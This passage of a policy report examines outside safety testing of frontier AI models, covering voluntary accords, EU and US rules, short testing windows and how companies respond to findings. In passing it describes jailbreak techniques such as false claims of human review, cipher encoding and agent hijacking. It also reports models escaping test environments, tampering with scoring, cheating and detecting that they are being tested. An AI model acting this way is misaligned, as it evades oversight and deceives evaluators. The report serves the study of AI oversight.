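The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The government task force that follows it up, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

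The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a first compliance review by the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is also no penalty for missing a date, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

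Neither the four layers nor the timetable gives the auditor a right to object to a particular release. The auditor assesses whether controls work, which concerns the company as much as any one model. An auditor could still tell the board committee that the controls for a forthcoming model are failing, and the committee would then be expected to make sure the company fixed them. This would amount to an objection, and it would reach directors, which few outside testers can count on today. But the company could launch the model while the committee was still considering the report or, in January, before the committee had even met. The accord also gives this access to the auditor and not to the people who red-teamed the model, unless the company hires the same organisation for both.

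Government reviewers may have more influence than auditors, but it is hard to tell how much. An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary framework under which developers share advanced models with the federal government. The framework was still confidential in September, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Until it is published, outsiders cannot check whether an official who thinks a model is too dangerous has any agreed way to say so.

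### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with a law that binds them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) records that outside evaluation was Measure 16 in the second draft. The final version keeps the requirement in its safety and security chapter. Companies that sign the chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most powerful models for systemic risks. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and adequate information security. A company may do without them if the new model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched early and found nobody suitable.

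The company also sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must describe whether and how outside evaluators' input informed the decision to release the model. This is the closest any existing rule comes to requiring a written answer, but the answer goes to the regulator, and the tester may never see it. A company could probably satisfy the rule with a couple of sentences, and the Code does not require it to delay the release if an evaluator disagrees.

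However, the regulator that reads that report, the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn, so an evaluator's objection that reaches the AI Office could lead to a delay if officials act on it.

Rules elsewhere mostly require less. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law, but the audit may come months before or after a given release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation in countries outside the leading AI powers. Ninety provided for self-assessment, and only thirty allowed for an independent third party.

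### The bills in Congress

None of the American proposals to let the federal government block a release has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Bill | Who would test | Who could stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, announced its introduction on 3 December |
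| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government, but without binding federal safety standards | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, leads it; the Republican co-lead of the first version has not joined |

The MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model could be released, whereas at present a model is released unless someone inside the company stops it. A verifier who found the evidence too weak would hardly need a right to object, since an unfavourable report could be enough to prevent approval. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already works, which suggests that officials have considerable informal influence over releases.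 In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation should require every AI company to have truly independent monitors inside it.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government's own staff would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them, and models would have to meet government standards. The sponsors make their case in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs points out that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. She promises civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

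That emergency power would matter most to a private tester, because it would apply almost immediately, while most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. A tester with an alarming finding could then write to an official with the power to postpone the launch. But the official would not have to reply unless the bill's final text required it.

An earlier House draft came closer to giving a tester's objection legal force. If a licensed verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block the release, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill. A judge would make the final decision, rather than the tester or the company. This looks like the best design so far for delaying a release, although a court might take longer than the company was willing to wait, and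 only licensed verifiers could use it.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act moved away from this kind of model-by-model judgement. Its verifiers would assess whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, and the Commerce Department would intervene only if there was an imminent catastrophic risk, as the newsletter Policy Gradients explains. The department could then suspend or restrict a model, including its use inside the company, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Each violation would cost up to $1 million per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

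A 2025 Senate bill went furthest. It would have banned developers from deploying advanced models unless they complied with a federal testing programme, and fined violators at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Immature tests and false alarms

Perhaps the most serious objection to this view is that nobody can yet measure the dangers well enough. METR's unreliable estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are one example. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to test an agent that works alone for hours. Even the Washington Examiner piece, which supports mandatory verification, says the necessary tests do not exist yet.

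Supporters can reply that the company relies on the same poor measurements when it decides to go ahead. If the evidence cannot show that a model is dangerous, it probably cannot show that the model is safe either, and a tester may reasonably object for that reason alone. This is a good argument for a written answer or a referral, which does little harm if the tester is wrong. It is a weaker argument for a hold, because a company could lose a great deal of money over a faulty test.

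False alarms would also become more common as companies invited more testers. Suppose twenty people test a model that is safe enough, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding otherwise. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them objects is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If one objection were enough to trigger a hold, most safe models would be delayed, and companies would respond by inviting fewer testers. Requiring two objections would reduce the chance of a false alarm to about 26 percent.

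But such a rule could also stop the microbiologist from delaying the release, even though they may be the only person on the project able to recognise the problem. It would make more sense to give every qualifying objection a written answer and a referral, and to delay the release only if a second expert has seen the evidence and agrees. The second expert would need to be available at short notice.

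Some evaluators, including METR, also do not want to certify that a model is safe. A right to object would not require this, because they would object when they thought a release was a mistake and otherwise report what they had tested. A licensing system fits less well with METR's position, because someone has to approve the release. Under the MONITOR Act the government would do that, but verifiers might still worry that the public would treat their reports as a guarantee.

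### Who would test, and who would pay

There may not be enough qualified people to run a system of holds. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that companies had done 68 percent of them internally. It could identify only a few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared repeatedly across developers. METR had to turn down a direct evaluation of GPT-5.5 because it lacked capacity. If every release needed a verdict from an organisation like METR, the queue would delay even models that nobody had objected to.

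Lawmakers can avoid the queue by setting a deadline, but a deadline can weaken the testing requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework in which the US government's testing centre, CAISI, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed the deadline, the developer could launch anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That seems plausible if the government can hire the people it needs, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* warns that regulators rarely have the expertise to design such evaluations.

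Letting testers object to a release takes less capacity than requiring approval of every model, because the testers are already in place and the extra work begins only when one of them objects.

Payment is a particular problem under the accord because each company hires the auditor who will judge its controls. Financial auditing has had the same conflict of interest for decades, with some serious failures, including Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron. Companies still pay their financial auditors, but a public body inspects the auditors and there is a legal duty to report certain problems. The accord has no equivalent of either safeguard. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies they audit. An annual report might reveal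 a pattern of leniency, but having a regulator choose the auditor and collect the fee from the company would do more to remove the incentive to be lenient.

### Competitors who do not wait

A company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival that does not, and the delay may not make the world any safer if the rival's model is just as dangerous. This is a strong argument against one company delaying releases on its own, but a much weaker one against a law that binds every developer in the market, which is one reason to prefer legislation to better contracts.

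Companies could also agree to delay releases together, though competitors who do so may risk an antitrust case. In July 2026 Sen. Adam Schiff and a bipartisan group of legislators proposed a bill that would let AI companies coordinate to delay or limit high-risk models, provided they did so solely to reduce security risks and gave written notice first. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) says the bill follows a law that has let companies share information about cyber threats for a decade. Under such a bill, a tester's objection to one model could prompt several developers to hold back similar models while they checked for the same fault.

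The bill would only permit such delays, and no American law can make a Chinese developer wait. A hold limited to two weeks would probably do little harm to an American company competing with a foreign rival, but a dispute lasting months could hurt it a good deal.

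## Whether testers get enough time, and at the right stage

Some testers have access to a model for less than two weeks. Their testing window, the time between first access and the deadline for results, limits what they can find and therefore what they can object to. Companies seldom publish these dates, so most of what outsiders know comes from a few system cards, remarks in testers' reports, and testers who have complained to journalists.

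### From six months to a few days

OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. Testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report of April 2025. Eight people who tested OpenAI's models, some of them employees and some outsiders, told the newspaper that they now had "just days" for work that had once taken several months.

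According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers got less than a week, and one current tester called the cut in testing time "reckless" and thought this was a time for more caution. Other accounts, such as Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), draw on the same report, so they are not separate evidence.

METR's experience partly supports the complaint. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the model in February 2025. Its work on o3 and o4-mini that spring spanned 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to o3 was more than two weeks and at most three. METR therefore probably had o3 for about as long as any other outside evaluator.

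Fifteen days is short, but it is twice what METR had for GPT-4.5. Comparing six months with days also exaggerates the drop, because six months was the length of OpenAI's whole testing effort, while the eight people were describing their own deadlines. Still, some outsiders used to get months too. OpenAI told the OECD that more than 100 red-teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its release in 2024.

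TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it tested o3 "in a relatively short time". METR used only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps) and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A tester who runs out of time on this kind of test will therefore usually underestimate the model. METR had the same problem with o1-preview in September 2024. It found that the model did not exceed the best public models it had evaluated, but could not confidently put an upper limit on what the model could do. A tester who objects based on such a result has to argue from what the test may have missed, which will not be very persuasive to a company keen to launch.

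METR has said less about time since then. Neither its report on GPT-5.6 Sol nor the summary of its GPT-5 evaluation in its *Progress Report* (2025) gives a number of days. The GPT-5 work suggests that information can make up for some of the missing time. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, and an automated review of the model's reasoning helped it determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Without that information, a tester would have had to look for sandbagging from the outside, which takes longer and gives weaker evidence.

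The most recent complaints come from July 2026. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they were getting far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios does not link the complaint to a particular company.

| Model and date of release | Tester | Time | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI staff and outsiders | About six months in all | Early checkpoints, for independent evaluators | TechBriefly; OpenAI |
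| GPT-4o, May 2024 | More than 100 red-teamers | Several months | Snapshots from different stages | OECD |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | A week | Earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's new models, April 2025 | People who spoke to the Financial Times | "Just days", sometimes under a week | Checkpoints that OpenAI calls nearly final | City AM |
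| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | No figure in METR's summary | Early checkpoints | METR; OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No figure in METR's report | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | METR |
| Unnamed models, July 2026 | People who spoke to Axios | In some cases days instead of weeks | Not specified | Axios |

Nearly all of this concerns OpenAI, which invites more outside testers than most developers and discloses more about them. In the 2025 survey, xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing of its model. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, reported giving more than three weeks of access with no limit on queries, which would be longer and less restricted than the access OpenAI gave. But it also wrote that it "intended" to share the model with evaluators, and it declined to name them, so nobody can check the figure.

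### OpenAI's reply

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded to the 2025 report by saying the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI also said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints testers saw were nearly identical to the final models. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to its updated Preparedness Framework.

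Automation can save time in testing, since a computer can put ten thousand known questions to a model overnight. It helps much less with dangers that nobody has thought to write a question about, and finding those is a large part of the reason for inviting outside testers.

Automation is also a poor answer to another complaint in the same report. OpenAI had committed to testing for misuse, such as the development of biological weapons, by training a model further on relevant data to see how dangerous it could become. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. These tests need custom datasets and outside experts, so a company in a hurry has an obvious reason to skip them. OpenAI replied that no common standard requires them and that it documents its methods openly. It did do such training for gpt-oss a few months later.

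### An illustration of what time buys

The table uses invented numbers to show how a short testing window reduces the chance of finding a flaw. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw that takes a tester 60 days to find on average, and that the chance of finding it is the same every day. The chance of finding it within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−t/60). The last column is for a tester who spends the first five days getting the software to work.

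| Testing window | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance if set-up takes five days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 3% |
| 15 days | 22% | 15% |
| 28 days | 37% | 32% |
| 180 days | 95% | 95% |

Time spent on set-up makes almost no difference to a tester with six months, but it takes away most of a tester's chance of finding a problem if they have only a week. OpenAI could send a set-up guide and working access a few days early without changing a launch date, and this would help the testers with the least time most.

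A real model may have several flaws of this kind. If it has ten, a tester with a week and no set-up to do will find at least one about 69 percent of the time, but will miss about nine on average. If the tester reports a flaw and the company fixes it, both may feel the process has worked, even though most of the flaws probably remain.

The illustration leaves out the number of testers and the use of automation. Four testers who search independently for a week have the same chance of finding a flaw as one tester with four weeks, and about 26 could match one tester with six months. In practice it would take more testers, because people with similar training tend to try the same things first. Automated testing could also raise the daily chance, but it would have to make the search about 26 times as fast for a week to equal six months. That seems possible for a flaw that resembles a known one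 but unlikely for a new kind.

The chance of finding a flaw isn't really constant either. Testers may do their best work in the third week, after learning how the model behaves, or they may find the easy problems on the first day and very little after that. Nobody has measured the average time to find a flaw. The figure of 60 days is loosely based on the two months that testers needed to discover some of GPT-4's capabilities, and some flaws take only hours to find.

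Drafts of the EU's Code of Practice mentioned 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, for evaluations. That is nearly twice as long as METR spent on o3, but in the illustration, testing for that long would still miss the flaw more often than not. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing since August 2025. However, Article 55, which contains that duty, sets no minimum number of days.

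A minimum testing period would also need a rule about when it starts. A tester may learn less from twenty days with a checkpoint that the company then retrains than from five days with the version that customers will get.

### What else uses up the days

Testers often cannot use all the time they have. Researchers told Axios that they frequently share a single connection to the model with other testers, and that their usage is capped. If five organisations share a connection that can handle only one large test at a time, ten days of access gives each about two days of testing. OpenAI said in the 2025 survey that outside evaluators had higher limits than ordinary customers but still had explicit caps, which could depend on what was technically feasible.

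Tests have also become more expensive, because a model that works alone for hours uses far more computing power than one that answers a question. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has released a free tool that continues a test only where the results aren't yet precise enough. This saves computing time but can't reduce the cost of the test material. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. To do that responsibly, his team would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One AI company suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

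The model may change while people are testing it. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave red-teamers who worked on images several checkpoints during the exercise and reported the results for all the checkpoints together. It says outside assessors received both early checkpoints and the versions it meant to launch, although METR evaluated earlier versions. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the released model was bad practice.

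This criticism seems a little harsh, since testing an early checkpoint gives the company time to fix what testers find. Results from testing only the final version apply to what customers get, but they arrive just days before the launch. The sensible arrangement is early access followed by a shorter check of the final version, though when a launch is running late, there is no time for the final check.

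Some models also recognise that they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and it lost data as well as time because the model cheated. When METR excluded the attempts in which the model had cheated, it had no attempts left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A year earlier, METR had caught o3 cheating in about 1 percent of its attempts, though in one task the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

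More days would let a tester repeat the spoiled runs, but would not help much with a model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. METR wrote that an ordinary test before release cannot show whether a model has learned to evade the company's monitoring, because a tester would need deep access to internal systems.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive tests all seem to arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. A tester who needs another week has to ask for it as a favour. Asking would be easier if the contract set out what happens when access starts late or breaks down, for instance that the deadline moves by the same number of days.

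### The repair that the UK institute could not check

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before its release. The institute judged it the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours.

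The institute's red-teamers then spent six hours testing the safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response. But the institute could not verify how well the final configuration worked, because the version it had to check was misconfigured, The Decoder reports.

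OpenAI said its own campaigns with outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. That may well be true, and the company can also monitor users and ban accounts. But before the release, the institute could confirm only that the model was dangerous when used by skilled people and that an earlier set of safeguards had failed. It could not confirm that the repaired safeguards worked, which anyone deciding about the release most needed to know.

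The institute also qualified its results from simulated networks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that these networks lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean that the model could break into a well-defended company.

The institute needed only six hours to find the jailbreak, but it did not get a chance to attack a working version of the repaired system. A few more days might have been enough for that. A company could prevent this problem by starting the last part of the testing window after its final change to the safeguards. If it changes them two days before launch, it must then either delay the launch or state in the system card that no outsider has tested the new version.

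Even a full set of results from a government tester might not have amounted to an objection. In their joint report on OpenAI's o1, the American and British institutes, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), wrote that readers should not use the findings to judge whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. They had tested a pre-release version and warned that an updated one might give different results. This limit is sensible for a partial test, but it means that a company can publish government results alongside a launch without anyone in government having called the launch acceptable.

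### Harm before the release date

All of this assumes that testing should be finished by the day of public release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks that date is no longer the one that matters. In a July 2026 post that Axios quotes, he wrote that "a smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already."

He had an example from that month, when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment during safety testing and got into Hugging Face's systems, with no human directing the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that OpenAI has considered as an assessor, investigated the breach. Apollo Research argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model that staff use internally could also try to corrupt the training of its successor, which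 outsiders might test months later without knowing where to look.

The argument is right about models that act on their own. Longer and earlier testing gives people more chances to find a problem, but a capable model also runs for more hours with weakened safeguards, a drawback that the earlier access Apollo demands does not remove. The breach happened during a safety test, and outside testers had similar accidents that summer, when OpenAI's models went beyond the limits of hacking tests at Irregular and the UK institute. Earlier access therefore makes sense only with better isolation.

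It is less convincing about misuse. A model that can help someone make a virus does little harm while only the company's staff can use it, unless someone steals it. The jailbreak in GPT-5.5 mattered because OpenAI was about to offer the model to the public. A tester's warning about misuse is still much less useful after release.

OpenAI has accepted at least part of Hobbhahn's argument. On 22 September 2026 it said it would let outside groups run safety assessments while it was training and evaluating its models, not only before launch. It was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, among others, but according to Constantin it did not name a partner or set terms at the time.

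The pilots that followed in November are long compared with earlier testing. Apollo's lasts four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. Neither pilot is set aside for testing one model. Apollo's covers four subjects, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, so it will mostly be judging how well the company looks for deception and similar behaviour. Both teams could find problems that no tester with a week and a capped connection would see, but a new model could still reach the public without either team having tested its final version.

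### What a tester can object to during training

A tester who arrives during training has no release to object to yet, so any objection has to concern another decision, such as whether to continue a training run, let a model use the internet during a test, or give it to staff for real work.

OpenAI has shown that it can stop at this stage. According to Gear Live (2026), on 20 July it shut down the service that provides isolated computing environments for training, after AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and after the Hugging Face breach it paused reinforcement learning on models headed for release. In both cases something had already gone wrong, whereas a tester would be asking OpenAI to stop based only on a warning, which is harder to justify to people who are paying for idle computers.

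When testers object early, the company has probably not announced a release date, so it can change course without embarrassment. It may also be able to correct the training that caused the fault instead of adding a filter afterwards. Apollo's advice on the early version of Claude Opus 4 is an example of an early objection, although it came from a conventional test, not an embedded one.

However, an early objection is easier to put off. The model that the tester examined will be out of date within weeks, and staff can reasonably reply that later training may fix the fault. Customers do not know that the model exists, so the prospect of public criticism puts less pressure on the company. The company may also have no deadline for responding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives a related warning that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have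 little influence on actual decisions.

OpenAI's safety reviews between the stages of a model's life could supply the missing deadline. If OpenAI had to answer an assessor's objection before the next review could end, each stage would have a deadline much like a release date. So far, however, OpenAI has promised outside testing only before the last review.

Release dates are becoming less definite too. In June 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, at the US government's request, and said in its system card that testing would continue before a broader release. A tester who ran out of time before the preview could still object before most people got the model, and would have evidence from real use that no earlier tester had. But a developer may treat a smooth preview with a few trusted partners as a reason to go ahead, even though the people most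 likely to misuse the model have not yet had access to it.

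## Whether companies act on what outside testers report

Even a tester with enough time and the right version of a model depends on the company to act on the results. It is hard to find out how often companies do, because the public sees only what the tester or the company chose to publish. The most thorough count so far is the Belfer Center study of November 2026, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler.

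### What the Belfer Center study counted

Casper and his co-authors gathered evaluation reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They split the reports into individual findings, picked out the worrying ones, and looked for public evidence that a company or policymaker had responded.

| Step | Number | Share |
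|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 | |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 | about 2.5 per report |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| Significant findings without an adequate public response from the company | 154 | 86% of significant findings |
| Significant findings with one | 25 | 14% of significant findings |

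A finding counted as adverse only if it was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a possible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. This standard is sensible because a company can't easily dismiss a danger that its industry's own rules describe. The criteria for significant risk were set in advance, which makes it harder to tailor them to the result.

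The headline figure depends most on how a response is defined. A response counted only if the company made a specific change that was proportionate to the risk, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the change publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding.

A company's response to a finding counts only if it describes a specific change and connects that change to the finding. Suppose a university team publishes a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If the company announces a month later that it has "strengthened protections against misuse", the announcement is too vague to count. If it describes a new filter that blocks this exact attack but doesn't mention the team's work, the announcement still doesn't count, even though the team got what it wanted.

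The study also found documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent, but only one of these cases involved binding action. A finding can therefore become part of a policy discussion without anyone having to change a model.

The study concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify. This is a narrower claim than that companies ignore 86 percent of serious findings.

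### Which way the errors run

When companies fix a reported flaw without saying so, the public record understates how often they act on outside testers' reports. A company may prefer not to describe a fix because the description would help attackers get around it, or may leave out the tester's name because its own staff had already found the same flaw. System cards don't reliably credit outside testers either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the cards vary substantially in how they describe outsiders' role and often omit details of the method.

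Of the 179 significant findings, 154 appear unanswered. For a majority of the 179 to have received an adequate response, companies would need to have dealt with at least 65 of those 154, or about 42 percent, without announcing it. That would be a lot of unannounced work, but it is possible.

Longpre and Appel point out that many researchers do not report the flaws they find, so some companies may also not have known about the flaw. The 86 percent figure therefore overstates companies' unwillingness to act, but it does not overstate how many flaws remain, because a flaw that nobody reported to the company is probably still there.

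Timing also pushes the figure up. The sample includes reports from August 2026 and the study came out on 18 November, so companies had less than four months to respond to the newest findings. That is enough time to add a filter but perhaps not to retrain a model.

The sample also mixes testers whom companies invited with academics who worked without any agreement. Invited testers probably get a response more often than the study's average, because they have a contact at the company and the company has already decided it wants their results. The study gives no separate figure for them.

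Other problems make the record look better than it is. It counts any response that a company documents, whether or not the response works. *Frontier AI Auditing* says companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk, so some of the 25 documented responses may have fixed less than the company believed. Crediting a tester with a change also doesn't prove that the tester caused it, since Anthropic might have retrained Claude Opus 4 without Apollo Research's advice.

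The effect of confidential findings is harder to judge. The study starts from published reports, so it leaves out flaws that testers reported only to the company. The true record could be better or worse than the study suggests, depending on whether companies fix most of these flaws or ignore them. Public accounts of confidential testing are probably too favourable, because a company can announce a successful repair whenever it likes, while a tester may need permission to describe a failure.

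The 86 percent figure probably overstates how often companies do nothing, and is better evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company has acted.

### Repairs after reports by government institutes

Two company posts of 12 September 2025 describe the best-documented repairs, and the caution about favourable publicity applies to both. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American institute, CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for the user.

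Early access helped CAISI's team understand the system, and the team later attacked the released version. In July 2025 it found two security vulnerabilities. At first the team thought other protections would stop an attacker from using them. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take over an AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

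OpenAI's work with the UK's AI Security Institute took longer. From May to August 2025 the institute attacked the safeguards that stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to develop biological weapons. It had prototypes of the safeguards and could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds of attack.

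The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the classifiers that detect harmful content. OpenAI also fixed product settings that let harmful material go in or come out without triggering moderation. By its account, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before they finished.

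Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks. Both institutes attacked several versions, including some used with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. They got past an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched the weakness. When a more sophisticated jailbreak encoded the whole harmful exchange, Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. It also improved its detection of requests hidden in ciphers or broken into harmless-looking pieces. When it wrote the post, Anthropic was still making improvements based on another jailbreak, which the testers had refined automatically from a weaker one.

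These are good examples of companies acting on outside findings, and the redesign is especially encouraging. But neither post gives a response rate to compare with the study's 14 percent. OpenAI says what "some" of the reports led to, but not whether any led to nothing. Anthropic gives examples of the vulnerabilities without saying how many the institutes found in total or when it made each repair.

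The evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. The UK institute could not confirm that OpenAI's repair of GPT-5.5 worked (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 23 April 2026). The security vendor Penligent, citing the GPT-5.6 system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the model's June launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks worked on long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them before release, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

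| Date | Institute and system | What the company did | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | Fixed two vulnerabilities after release | OpenAI mentions none |
| May to August 2025 | UK institute, OpenAI's biological safeguards | Changed classifiers, enforcement and product settings, around two launches | The institute thought the safeguards much stronger, according to OpenAI |
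| By September 2025 | Both, Anthropic's classifiers | Patched some flaws and redesigned the safeguards, before and after release | Anthropic mentions none, but kept giving access to newer versions |
| April 2026 | UK institute, GPT-5.5 | Updated the safeguards several times | The institute could not check the final version |
| By June 2026 | UK institute, GPT-5.6 | Took measures against the reported attacks before release | The institute expected similar attacks to succeed |

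The GPT-5.6 case shows that a company can fix every flaw a tester reports without addressing an objection to the release. If a tester finds a jailbreak in each round, that is good evidence that the next round would turn up another. Even if the company blocks each attack, the tester might reasonably conclude that the safeguards as a whole aren't ready. A record that lists only flaws and repairs would make the process look like a complete success.

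OpenAI could fairly reply that no safeguard is perfect, and that a rule against releasing a model until nobody can break it would block every release. It is more useful to measure how much skill and time an attack requires. Government testers have advantages that criminals lack. In the 2025 work, for example, OpenAI switched off its system for banning accounts and gave the UK institute details of the safeguards' design. A jailbreak that takes such a team a few hours may take a criminal much longer. But the company and the tester need to agree beforehand how much effort an attack should require, or each can interpret the same result in its own favour.

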